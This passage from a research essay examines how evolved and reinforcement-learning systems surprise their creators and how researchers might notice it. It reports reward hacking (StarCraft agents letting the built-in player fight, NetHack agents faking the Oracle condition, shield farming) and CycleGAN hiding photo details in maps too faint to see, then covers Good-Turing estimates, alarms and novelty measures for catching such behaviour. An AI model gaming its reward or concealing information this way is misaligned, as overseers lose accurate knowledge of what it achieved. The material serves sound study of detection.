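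The researchers also needed help to notice the doubled genomes in Avida. Reviewers of their submitted paper on sexual reproduction and the structure of genomes pointed out that some of the data had two peaks, which largely matched the populations with and without doubled genomes. Averages can easily hide such a split. If half the populations had genomes of 50 instructions and half had genomes of 100, the average would be 75, a length that none of them had.

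### When the reward keeps rising

Reinforcement learning researchers usually track training by plotting the reward, which should rise as the agent improves. Dharna and colleagues describe two experiments in which the reward looked good and the problem went unnoticed until somebody looked at what the agents were doing.

In Foerster's StarCraft experiment, the agents left the fighting to the game's built-in player. The reward presumably depended only on who won, and the agents did win more often, so the reward graph looked the same as if they had learned to fight.

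Another exploit from the same benchmark would have been easier to catch with numbers. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the designers had rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One type of enemy has shields that recover over time, and the agents learned to let them recover and then damage them again. If an enemy had 100 points of shield and 100 of health, killing it at once would earn 200 points, while draining its shield ten times would earn 1,000 without a kill. The reward would rise while the number of kills fell, so graphing both would show the problem. In Foerster's case, a graph of wins would have looked fine too. A record of how often the agents' own commands were in force would have exposed the trick, but nobody would have had much reason to keep one beforehand.

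The other experiment used NetHack, a 1987 game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. In the benchmark's hardest exploration task, the agent receives a reward only when it finds the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a second source of reward. They showed a language model pairs of messages from the game, such as reports of killing a monster or starving, and asked which it preferred. They then trained a small network to turn these preferences into a reward, and trained agents on a weighted sum:

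total reward = α₁ × (reward learned from the language model) + α₂ × (reward from the task).

On the Oracle task, this combination succeeded about 30% of the time, though Dharna and colleagues put the rate at 40%. Klissarov and colleagues note that no one had previously reported meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

When the researchers analyzed the agent's games, they found that it never went down to the Oracle. It stayed on the first level and looked for a yellow mold, a monster that it killed and ate. Eating the mold makes the player hallucinate, so every monster's appearance keeps changing at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the benchmark recorded a success because its code checked only for the Oracle's symbol beside the agent.

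A surprisingly high score was not enough to reveal the problem here, as it had been for Krenn, because researchers hope that a new method will do better than the old ones. Recording the dungeon level of each success would have exposed the exploit, since the Oracle is never on the first level.

The flaw had been in the benchmark before anyone triggered it. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers guessed the language model's preferences had strengthened the search and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. This fits another result in the 2023 paper, where agents trained only on the learned reward killed more monsters and stayed alive longer, since an agent that lives longer has more time to find a mold. Klissarov and colleagues call the general problem "misalignment by composition", meaning that a reward that produces sensible behavior by itself can produce the wrong behavior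 when combined with the task reward.

Some exploits are easy to notice because the agent visibly fails to reach the goal. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red with a reward for screens unlike those it had already seen. At first the agent explored well and quickly left the starting room, but then it stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new images. Whidden studied the spot, found the cause and raised the threshold for what counted as new.

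Looking at the output does not always help, either. CycleGAN, an image system, learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. Chu and colleagues found that it hid details of each photograph in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. In one example, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the restored photograph, although the map showed plain gray there. The map looked normal on its own, so someone would have to compare all three images to notice the problem.

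### Experiments on noticing the unexpected

In a 1999 psychology experiment by Simons and Chabris, people watched a video and counted the passes between basketball players. About half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk into the scene. Hardly anyone misses the gorilla when watching without counting.

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, made a version for data analysis. They gave students two files, one for men and one for women, that supposedly contained the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. One group had to test three specific hypotheses about steps, sex and body mass, and say whether they could conclude anything else. The other was asked only what they concluded. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index would see a waving gorilla.

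| Group | Found the gorilla | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Three hypotheses to test | 5 | 14 |
| Open question only | 9 | 5 |

In Yanai and Lercher's study, 64% of students without a hypothesis found the gorilla, compared with 26% of students with one, so those without were about two and a half times as likely to find it. Yanai and Lercher write that they were almost five times more likely, but this misreads their own statistic, an odds ratio of 4.8.

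The evidence is also weaker than the reported P value of 0.034 may suggest. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau calculated that the results were about six times as likely if having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla as if it makes no difference. Someone who initially thought both equally likely should then be about 86% confident in the effect. The factor fell to three when the calculation also allowed for an effect in the opposite direction. Wagenmakers and Gronau found the effect plausible and hoped for a larger experiment.

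The students could answer the three questions without making a plot, and those with hypotheses often didn't make one, so they missed the gorilla. Similarly, a researcher studying evolved systems can tell whether the average score has risen without ever watching a creature move. The students with hypotheses were also more likely to give up early or not attempt the exercise, but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21).

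People can miss things while looking straight at them. *The data-hypothesis relationship* (Felin, Koenderink and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which expert radiologists searched lung scans for small nodules. Researchers had added a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule, and 83% of the radiologists missed it. A researcher who watches a video only to check that a robot is moving forward could presumably overlook strange behavior in the same way.

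Felin and colleagues cite this experiment to dispute Yanai and Lercher's conclusion. They argue that everyone looks at data with some expectation, and that what people see depends on the question they bring. Radiologists asked to look for anything unusual would presumably have found the gorilla. They also object that everyone recognizes a gorilla, but a scientific discovery does not stand out until somebody has a theory that makes it relevant.

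None of these experiments involved people running an evolutionary search, so they can only suggest what happens in one. The cases in the table give each side some support. Krcah's falling poles and the broken programs with perfect scores resemble the gorilla, because anyone who looked could see that something was wrong. The Aevol results fit the objection better, because Duret recognized a discovery in Knibbe's "trivial" result only by knowing that theory had predicted just half of it.

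## What do chance sightings say about what went unseen?

Knibbe might have dropped her result on genome size if she had not met Duret in a corridor. Other researchers have presumably dropped results that nobody else heard about. Nobody can list those results, but the way the two collections were compiled, along with some simple statistics, gives an idea of how many could be missing.

### How the editors found the stories

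The first collection grew out of a suggestion Elizabeth Ostrowski made at the Digital Evolution Laboratory more than ten years earlier. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes. They made everyone behind a chosen submission a co-author, following Tim Taylor's approach to an earlier paper.

Dharna and colleagues spread their call through professional networks and social media. They also wrote to researchers who seemed likely to have a story, including people who had already told them one, for instance over drinks at a conference. Ten of their 26 anecdotes come from public sources such as interviews, blog posts and papers. They count the other 16 as new, although four of these were already partly public. They credited contributors by name but did not make them co-authors, because co-authorship had caused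 "many challenges" the first time. They also opened an online repository where anyone can submit more anecdotes.

The editors' call asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and included a sample anecdote to show how surprising a story should be. Much of the resulting paper is about loopholes, but this is weak evidence that loopholes outnumber useful discoveries, because the editors had asked for loopholes.

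Before an editor can choose a story, somebody has to see the behavior, think it worth remembering and answer the call for submissions. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why surprises rarely get into research papers. Many scientists consider surprise too subjective to report. The surprising behavior often had nothing to do with the research question, or got in its way. And papers usually describe only the final, successful experiments. Researchers tend to fix the bug and move on, and Lehman and colleagues think that many stories have already been lost as researchers retired.

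### What checking a memory can show

Lehman and colleagues call their collection "fact-checked", and both teams consulted the people who had run the experiments wherever they could. This establishes that a named person ran the experiment and stands by the account. Where a paper, a video or a saved genome exists, other people can also check the behavior, but it is harder to check whether it surprised the researchers.

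Published papers sometimes differ from the anecdotes on details, such as the evolved lens system's margin of victory or the NetHack agent's success rate. In both cases, the papers confirm that the event happened. No such comparison is possible for the stacked carbon atoms.

A famous story about neural networks shows how an account can change when it has no named witness. In the usual version, the US Army trains a network to find tanks in photographs. It seems to work perfectly until somebody notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. The network has learned to recognize the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which contradict each other. In some, the network separates American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. In others, it has learned the angle of the shadows instead of the weather.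 Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, told the story as fact in 2011 and blamed two rolls of film that had been developed differently.

Several people searched for the story's original source for more than five years and found only secondary sources citing one another. The story probably began with a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked about an early neural network project at a conference in the 1960s. The project's researchers had chosen their photographs to avoid the problem.

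A story can also change within a year. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a network badly, so that it told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would spot the fault. By 2017 a writer was presenting the fault as an accident.

The anecdotes in the two collections are much better evidence than the tank story, because someone who was there vouches for nearly all of them. A few rest on one person's memory of events decades ago, so they deserve more caution.

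### Nobody counted the runs

One well-documented case proves that a behavior can happen. Dozens of cases from robots, circuits, games and digital organisms make it very unlikely that surprises are peculiar to one program or laboratory. But these cases do not show how often surprises happen, because nobody counted the runs without them.

Suppose that everyone who saw the first call had made 100,000 runs between them, an invented figure. The 90 submissions would then fit any of these situations:

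| Share of runs with a surprise | Number of surprises | Share of them that reached the editors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% |

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". The number of stories they collected cannot support this. Their remark that experienced researchers all know the phenomenon is better evidence, but it is about how many researchers have seen surprises rather than how many runs produce them. If one run in 200 produced a surprise, a researcher who made 1,000 runs over a career would see about five, and would rightly call surprises a normal part of the work.

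The same paper proposed a survey to measure how often researchers experience surprise. It noted that the survey would still rely on self-reports, and that avoiding them would probably require expensive methods, such as recording physiological signals while experimenters work. No such survey seems to have appeared since, and the 2026 sequel gathered more stories instead. Even a survey would count only the surprises that somebody noticed.

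### How many runs does someone have to watch?

Suppose that 1% of runs contain a certain behavior and that a researcher watches 20 runs chosen at random. The chance that all 20 lack the behavior is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so the researcher has only an 18% chance of seeing it. To have a 95% chance, the researcher would have to watch about 300 runs.

By the same calculation, if 14% of runs contained the behavior, a researcher who watched 20 runs would still miss it about 5% of the time. Not seeing the behavior in 20 runs therefore rules out only rates above about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

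| Runs watched | Chance of seeing a behavior found in 10% of runs | In 1% of runs | In 0.1% of runs | Highest rate compatible with seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 0.5% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 2% | 14% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | 1% |

The organism that counted 127 steps evolved in one of 50 Avida populations, which suggests a rate of about 2%, although the rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%. At a rate of 2%, 20 populations would have had a one in three chance of producing such an organism. The Q\*bert bug turned up in one of three training runs, which is compatible with any rate from about 1% to 91%.

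These figures assume that anyone who watches a run containing the behavior will notice it, but the gorilla experiments suggest that some people will miss it. If people notice the behavior only half the time, they need to watch about 600 runs rather than 300.

### What the behaviors seen only once reveal

Surprises can be common even when each one is rare. Suppose every run shows one of 100 behaviors, all equally likely. The chance that a given behavior is still unseen after 20 runs is (1 − 1/100)²⁰, or about 82%, by a formula given in *The Statistical Compass* (2026). On average, the researcher has seen about 18 behaviors and missed 82.

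The researcher doesn't know that there are 100 behaviors, but can still estimate how much is missing by counting the behaviors that have appeared exactly once. Alan Turing devised the method during the Second World War while working on the Enigma codes, and his colleague I. J. Good later developed it. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next run shows something new ≈ f₁ / n,

where *n* is the number of runs watched and *f₁* is the number of behaviors seen exactly once. If a researcher has watched 50 runs and seen three behaviors only once each, the estimate is 3/50, or 6%.

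This works because the next run should be much like the last of the 50 runs after they are shuffled. That last run shows something new only if its behavior appeared in none of the other 49. If each run shows one behavior, exactly three of the 50 runs meet this condition, so the last run would show something new 6% of the time.

In the example with 100 behaviors, about 16.5 will on average have appeared exactly once after 20 runs, so the estimate is 16.5/20, or 83%. This is close to the true chance that the next run shows something new, which is 82%.

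The estimate gives the chance of a new behavior but not the number of behaviors still unseen. The 6% could come from one behavior that occurs in 6% of runs or from 60 behaviors that each occur in 0.1%. A related formula, *f₁*² / (2 × *f₂*), gives a rough minimum for the number unseen, where *f₁* and *f₂* are the numbers of behaviors seen exactly once and exactly twice. With three seen once and one seen twice, the minimum is 4.5, so at least four or five more behaviors probably remain.

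Digital evolution researchers could borrow this method from software testing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to find bugs. It treats each input as a captured animal and each distinct route through the software's code as a species. If no input has caused an error so far, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next one will, because an error would be a new kind of behavior (*Assurances in Software Testing*, 2018). Most new behaviors are not errors, though. Likewise, the 6% above covers every new behavior, including harmless ones.

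Böhme tested the estimates on six programs with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found them reasonably accurate. His samples were enormous, because a fuzzer can run a million tests in a few minutes. In an ecological survey he cites, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from about half a hectare of rain forest. A person watching videos of evolved robots gathers observations at a rate closer to that of the survey.

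### When the estimate goes wrong

The method assumes that each behavior's chance of appearing stays constant. This holds across separate runs of one experiment with different random seeds, but not across successive generations within a run, because each generation descends from the last.

Böhme's own experiments show the problem. He used AFL, a fuzzer that saves inputs that reach new code and mutates them further, much as an evolutionary search does. In one test, AFL had executed 70.5% of a program's statements after ten minutes. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the real figure was 83.3%, because one discovery had opened the way to many others. Forecasts from an hour onward were accurate to within a percentage point. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz studied fuzzers of this kind again in *Estimating residual risk in greybox fuzzing* (2021) and, according to *Large-Scale Empirical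 Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), found that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs.

The estimate can also be too high when new things turn up together. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of an imaginary program whose 100th test enters a long, unexplored branch. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the tests that contain something seen only once, which gives three of the 100 tests, or 3%. On eight real programs, the typical error of this version was a fifth as large as the original's. For the 50 runs above, if all three of the behaviors seen once had appeared in the same run, the corrected estimate would be 2% instead of 6%.

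The estimate also depends on which behaviors the researcher counts as the same. If the three behaviors seen once are grouped as "odd gaits", they become one behavior seen three times, and the estimate drops from 6% to zero. Ecologists have similar trouble. Böhme cites an experiment in which experts were right only 60% of the time when they judged whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee. Evolved behaviors are probably harder to sort because they have no agreed categories.

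Finally, the estimate covers only what the search can reach. Böhme compares this to a net that cannot catch animals smaller than its mesh. A different simulator, a longer run or a stronger algorithm can produce behaviors that had no chance of appearing before. For example, earlier algorithms had not found the flaw in the NetHack benchmark, so an estimate based on their runs could not have accounted for it. Dharna and colleagues advise researchers never to assume that an environment is free of such flaws.

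### Skills that do not raise the score

All these calculations assume that researchers don't favor any kind of run or candidate when choosing what to watch. In practice, most people watch the highest-scoring candidates, because those are the results of the experiment. A run like Sims's tests up to 30,000 bodies. If one body in 1,000 had a skill unrelated to its score, about 30 would have it, but probably none would be among the few that anyone watched.

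The winner itself may have abilities that nobody sees. A creature bred for walking might also be able to climb, but observers won't discover this if its simulated world is flat.

The 2018 collection includes some traits that gave no advantage, such as the fin on Krcah's swimming creature and the costly secretion genes in Aevol, but people found both by looking at something other than the score. A trait that affects neither the score nor anything else researchers normally look at is unlikely to become an anecdote, so the collections are a better guide to exploits than to hidden abilities.

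This worry is less of a concern for exploits, because selection makes a successful trick common enough to notice. Suppose a trick arises in one of 300 creatures and the number of creatures that have it doubles every generation. It will fill the population within nine generations, and a researcher who then watches almost any creature will see it. Sims did not need to look at 30,000 bodies to learn that his creatures were falling over. For a trick that greatly improves fitness, the chance of discovery depends mainly on how many candidates the search tests, and a search can test far more than a person can watch.

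This works only if the run finds the trick, and two of the three Q\*bert runs did not. It also tends to reveal one exploit at a time. For example, the carbon search produced its second violation of physical law only after the physicists had patched the first.

A trick can also spread without being obvious. The program that read future machine availability scored only slightly better than legitimate ones, and Ofria's Avida organisms spread because they looked harmless in the test.

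## Which systematic methods find unplanned behavior, and what do they miss?

Researchers who rely on chance mostly see tricks that spread through a population or produce a strange score. A systematic test is planned in advance and applied to every run, or to a known sample of runs. It doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious, but it finds only the kind of evidence it was designed to detect.

### Testing the winner

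The cheapest checks look only at the best candidate once a run has finished.

One method is to rerun the candidate with a shorter time step and see whether its score changes, because a real creature's speed doesn't depend on how finely a computer divides time. Sims's twitching swimmers and the vibrating soft robots got their speed from long steps, so they would have failed this check. Sims's falling towers would have passed, because they obey real physics. Feldt's aircraft brakes would probably have passed too, since a number too large to store rolls over at any step length. A second simulator written by other people is more likely to catch that kind of fault. Legitimate gaits can also fail the check, because tiny differences in when a foot lands grow over time, so a changed score is a reason to inspect the candidate rather than discard it.

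Another check is to change the test inputs. Shuffling the food and poison defeated Ellefsen's alternating networks. This check works only if the researcher changes the right thing. When Ofria randomized the numbers in his Avida test, some fast-replicating organisms still passed.

Testing every combination of inputs avoids this problem when there are few inputs, as with Hodjat's 11-input multiplexer. At a million tests per second, a full check of the next three multiplexer sizes would take about one second for 20 inputs, 38 hours for 37, and 37 million years for 70. Full coverage also doesn't fix a bad test. GenProg's empty list would pass the check for sorted order on every input.

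Researchers can also disable a candidate's parts one at a time and see what breaks. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019), in *The MODES Toolbox*, describe a standard way of doing this for genomes. They replace each instruction with one that does nothing and count the original as meaningful if fitness drops. They advise against deleting instructions in Avida, because the number of instructions between two others can carry information. For example, the organism that counted 127 steps got its target number from an instruction's position in the genome, so deleting anything earlier would have changed the number.

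Disabling the sensors of Ellefsen's networks would have shown immediately that most of the sensors made no difference. But testing parts one at a time misses backups, because if a genome contains two working copies of a function, disabling either one alone does no harm. A genome of 50 instructions takes 50 tests to cover each instruction alone, 1,225 to cover every pair, and about a million billion to cover every combination.

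### Checks that run all the time

Ofria's isolated test had failed, but his final fix, tracking replication rates along each lineage, worked because it measured what selection favored. This method requires a record of every lineage, and it misses abilities that don't change the replication rate.

Researchers can also write down in advance what should never happen and have the computer check for it. Cully's team discovered the elbow walk because it had expected one cell of its archive to stay empty. Another rule that is easy to write is that a simulated body should not gain more energy than its muscles put in. In the spring example from Sims's simulator, each step of 0.01 seconds adds 4% to the energy of the fast spring and 0.04% to that of the slow one. An alarm set at 1% per step would have detected the fast motion on its first step but missed the slow one.

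Such a list can include only what its author thought of, and some of its entries will be wrong. Hodjat's minimum number of rules, Krenn's limit of nine dimensions and Cully's unreachable cell were all mistaken beliefs about what was possible. They led to discoveries because people investigated the results that contradicted them. If the program had deleted every gait that landed in the supposedly unreachable cell, the researchers would have missed the elbow walk.

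This is a small version of a problem that Dharna and colleagues regard as fundamental for AI safety, which is how to keep a system's behavior acceptable without losing its ability to surprise people usefully. An alarm that calls a person keeps both possibilities open, but it uses up that person's time. Suppose an automatic detector catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 1% of honest candidates. These are invented rates, applied here to 10,000 candidates:

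| Candidates that use an exploit | Exploits flagged | Honest candidates flagged | Share of flags that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

When exploits are rare, most alarms are false, even with a detector that sounds very accurate. The detector is still useful, because someone who watches the 109 flagged candidates in the top row sees nine exploits, while someone who watches 109 random candidates will probably see none.

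### Counting what survives

An open-ended system such as Tierra has no winner to test and no intended solution to compare it with. In *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, Bedau and Packard (1992) proposed measuring evolutionary activity, which they defined as the rate at which a population absorbs useful genetic innovations. They simulated bugs that looked for food on a grid. Each bug had a table of 1,024 genes, one for every pattern of food it could sense, and each gene gave a distance and direction to move. Moving used up food, so a gene that bugs kept using for many generations was presumably helping them find enough food to make up for it.

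Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, simplified the count so that they could compare very different systems. The researcher first chooses a type of component, such as a genotype (one particular genome) or a family of fossil animals. Each component gets a counter, *a*, that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. If *D* is the number of components present, then

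mean activity = (sum of all the counters) / D

new activity = (sum of the counters between a₀ and a₁) / D.

The window from a₀ to a₁ marks the age at which survival starts to seem due to more than chance. To find it, Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation. The shadow had the same mutation rate and the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but the computer chose at random which individuals reproduced and which died, so adaptation could not help anything in the shadow survive.

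In one run of Echo, a model by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate, genotypes with a count of about 210,000 were equally common in the real run and its shadow. Bedau and colleagues therefore set the window around that count, from 170,000 to 250,000. If three genotypes had counts of 10,000, 40,000 and 220,000, the mean activity would be 90,000. Only the count of 220,000 falls inside the window, so the new activity would be 220,000 / 3, or about 73,000.

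They then sorted systems into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Echo with almost no mutation, or with extremely frequent mutation |
| 2, bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3, unbounded activity | Keeps growing | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record since the Cambrian period |

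The fossil data covered 7,111 families of organisms in one catalogue and 3,358 families of marine animals in another. No Echo run reached class 3, and Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system would.

Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, answered with a series of toy models, the last of which showed unbounded activity. He called their success "underwhelming" and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics measure. One reason, according to Dolson and colleagues, is that activity can keep growing in a population where nothing changes. A component that selection preserves unchanged keeps adding to its counter, while its counterpart in the random shadow soon disappears. Channon suggested using the median instead of the mean, which helps unless more than half of the components stay unchanged.

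In Tierra, with genotypes as the components, these statistics would have shown that the 45-instruction parasite was new and how long it had lasted. Someone would still have had to read its code to learn that it was running its neighbors' copy procedure.

### Four measures in one toolbox

Dolson and colleagues treat open-endedness as a matter of degree and offer four separate measures of it in a toolbox called MODES (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems). They replace the shadow run, which is hard to add to many systems, with a simpler filter. The computer labels every organism at one moment, passes the labels on to offspring, and checks some generations later which labels remain. The measures count only components whose descendants last that long.

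Suppose genotypes A and B survived at the previous check, and C at some earlier one. The survivors now are A, C and D. They make up 50%, 25% and 25% of the filtered population and have 12, 15 and 9 meaningful instructions, respectively.

| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Survivors that were absent from the previous check | 2 (C and D) |
| Novelty | Survivors that no earlier check had recorded | 1 (D) |
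| Complexity | Meaningful instructions in the most complex survivor | 15 |
| Ecology | Diversity, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each survivor's share | 1.5 |

Dolson and colleagues tried the measures on a well-understood model in which short strings of bits evolve on a fixed, rugged fitness landscape. In one version, similar strings had to share their fitness. This raised the measures of change and ecology but not novelty, so the population was returning to strings it had already produced. Someone who measured only change could have mistaken this for continuing invention.

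They also ran Avida 30 times under each set of conditions. Without rewarded tasks, complexity rose quickly, then fell and leveled off as the organisms became more efficient copiers. When the organisms could earn rewards for logic functions, complexity was still rising at the end of the runs. Lisa Soros had already used an earlier version of the toolbox on Chromaria, a world of colored circles that must find a matching background before they can reproduce. She removed three conditions that she thought open-ended evolution needed, and found strong evidence that change and novelty depended on each of them.

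The measures can be wrong when the tests they rely on are flawed. Ofria's organisms stopped copying themselves when they received the test's inputs. If a researcher had used those same inputs to look for meaningful instructions, such an organism would have had a fitness of zero whether or not an instruction was disabled. No instruction would have seemed to matter, so the organism's measured complexity would have been zero even as it took over the population. That mismatch might have revealed the trick, but only to someone who compared the organism's measured complexity with its spread.

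*Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) found that novelty, complexity, and adaptation were only loosely connected in the system it examined, so measuring one cannot replace measuring the others. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes the toolbox as ambitious but limited to specific systems, and notes that researchers still don't fully agree on what open-ended evolution is.

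### A vision model as the audience

All these statistics need a component to count. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, 2024) instead use a model trained on ordinary images to judge what a simulation looks like. Their method, ASAL, mostly relies on CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions to turn both into lists of numbers. Similar images get similar lists, and an image's list is also similar to the list for text that describes it well.

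ASAL searches the rules of a simulated world, not the creatures inside it, in three ways:

- It can look for a world whose images match a written description.
- It can look for a world that keeps producing images unlike its own earlier ones.
- It can look for a set of worlds that all look different from each other.

For the search for continuing novelty, ASAL compares each image with every earlier image from the same run and keeps the highest similarity. It then averages these values over time:

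repetition = average over T of [highest similarity between image T and any earlier image].

The search favors low values. A pattern that flashes between two images gets the maximum value from the third image onward, because each image exactly matches an earlier one. Kumar and colleagues report flocking patterns and self-organizing cells that nobody had seen before. They also report grid worlds that are, by this measure, as open-ended as Conway's Game of Life, a famous artificial life program.

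Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, added a second model that generates the next target description from a video of the current world. They argued that fixing the descriptions in advance leaves no chance to notice a promising accident. They ran eight rounds from each of nine starting phrases, such as "a caterpillar", in Lenia, a smooth relative of the Game of Life.

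The novelty score is one minus an image's highest similarity to anything earlier in the same run. When each round targeted only the newest description, the score rose by 0.009 ± 0.004 between the first and last rounds. When each round targeted all the descriptions so far, it rose by 0.002 ± 0.004, so the true change could easily be zero. The scores averaged 0.052 and 0.049, meaning that an image was typically about 95% similar to something earlier in the run, as measured by the model. The model that wrote the descriptions also got stuck, and when it started from "a flower", it proposed "fragment" in each of the last four rounds.

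A search of this kind would probably have separated the elbow-walking robot from the upright ones, because it looks so different. It would have been much less likely to detect the trick of Ofria's organisms, which was invisible, or the pattern that CycleGAN hid in its maps, which was too faint for people to see. Kumar and colleagues say that their method moves the subjective part of the judgment into the model, which acts as a proxy for a human observer. A model that responds to images as people do is also likely to miss some of the same things.

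ASAL also uses the model's judgment to decide which worlds to develop further. Any search that optimizes a judge's score can end up exploiting the judge, as the first version of Rainbow Teaming did. *TerraLingua* kept observation and selection separate for this kind of reason. Its "AI Anthropologist" uses language models to read the logs and describe individual agents, groups and texts, but nothing they write goes back into the world. The descriptions can still be wrong, but because they don't affect which agents reproduce, evolution cannot exploit their errors.

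### Someone chooses the dimensions first

In 1998, Bedau and colleagues described a weakness these methods share, which they called the "emergence" problem. Their statistics work only once someone has defined the components, so they cannot directly detect a new kind of component. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual workaround, which is to define an enormous space of possible organisms and start the population in a small corner of it. New things can then keep appearing for a long time, until the space is exhausted.

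Tim Taylor's *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) explains why a large space may not be enough. It distinguishes three degrees of novelty by how much a researcher must change the description of the system. An exploratory novelty fits the existing description, such as a snake with a few more vertebrae. An expansive novelty needs a new entry in that description, built from familiar concepts, such as a new species of a known genus in a new niche. A transformational novelty needs a new concept. Taylor's example for virtual creatures is flight in a world where everything had moved along the ground before. A program that records speed and foot contact would log the first flying creature as a fast one whose feet seldom touch the ground.

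Cully's archive could have lost the elbow walk in a similar way, because it sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground and did not record elbow contact. The robot walked on its back with no foot touching the ground, which put the gait in a cell thought impossible to fill. If one foot had touched the ground a quarter of the time, the gait would have landed in an ordinary cell, where a faster upright gait with the same foot pattern could have replaced it.

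Bedau and colleagues reasonably replied that a major innovation usually leaves traces at several levels. They suggest that statistics about cell types would jump when multicellular life appeared, even if nobody had defined a multicellular organism. Some of the earlier cases support this claim. Tierra's parasites showed up in a measure as crude as genome length, and Ofria learned of the halting trick because replication rates rose. However, researchers can tell from a trace only that something has happened. In Aevol, for example, they could easily see which populations kept secreting, but had to read the genomes by hand to find out why.

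Another answer is to let a program define the components afterwards. Packard and colleagues describe a study of patents in which a learning algorithm looked for new clusters of inventions as the records came in, and a cluster counted as interesting if the algorithm could detect it statistically. Nobody has to name the kinds in advance, but somebody still has to choose the data and the algorithm. Counting new things is also not enough by itself. Packard and colleagues discuss a deliberately simple system, built by Hintze, that would count as endlessly innovative because it never stops producing new entities, even though they are all statistically much the same.

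### What people are still needed for

People watching a run also have expectations, but they don't have to fix them before it starts. Stanley noticed wheels in his alien face even though he wasn't measuring how much it resembled a car. Kumar and colleagues cite a study that found human choices were essential to open-ended evolution on Picbreeder, the website where this happened. They also note that some researchers think open-endedness is by definition impossible to quantify.

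Researchers don't have time to watch every simulation in full. The largest worlds that Bejjani and colleagues simulated have more than a million cells, and a run lasts two million steps, which takes about ten hours on one graphics processor. At 30 steps per second, a person would need more than 18 hours to watch one run, and would have to take in the whole map at once. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their solutions regularly, but at this scale they can look at only a selection.

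Automatic methods can choose most of the candidates to watch. A researcher could watch the highest scorers, those that set off an alarm, and those that a novelty measure ranks most unusual. The selection should also include a few candidates picked at random, because only those are chosen without relying on someone's idea of what matters. Lehman and colleagues also advise thinking like an adversary, which is best done before the run. Someone who asks how a body could score well at jumping without jumping has a good chance of thinking of a tall one, and each answer can become another alarm.

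The gorilla experiments suggest giving viewers an open question as well as a specific one. Viewers could write one line about anything odd in each video, which would take almost no effort. Their notes would also record when nobody saw anything unusual, information the anecdotes leave out.
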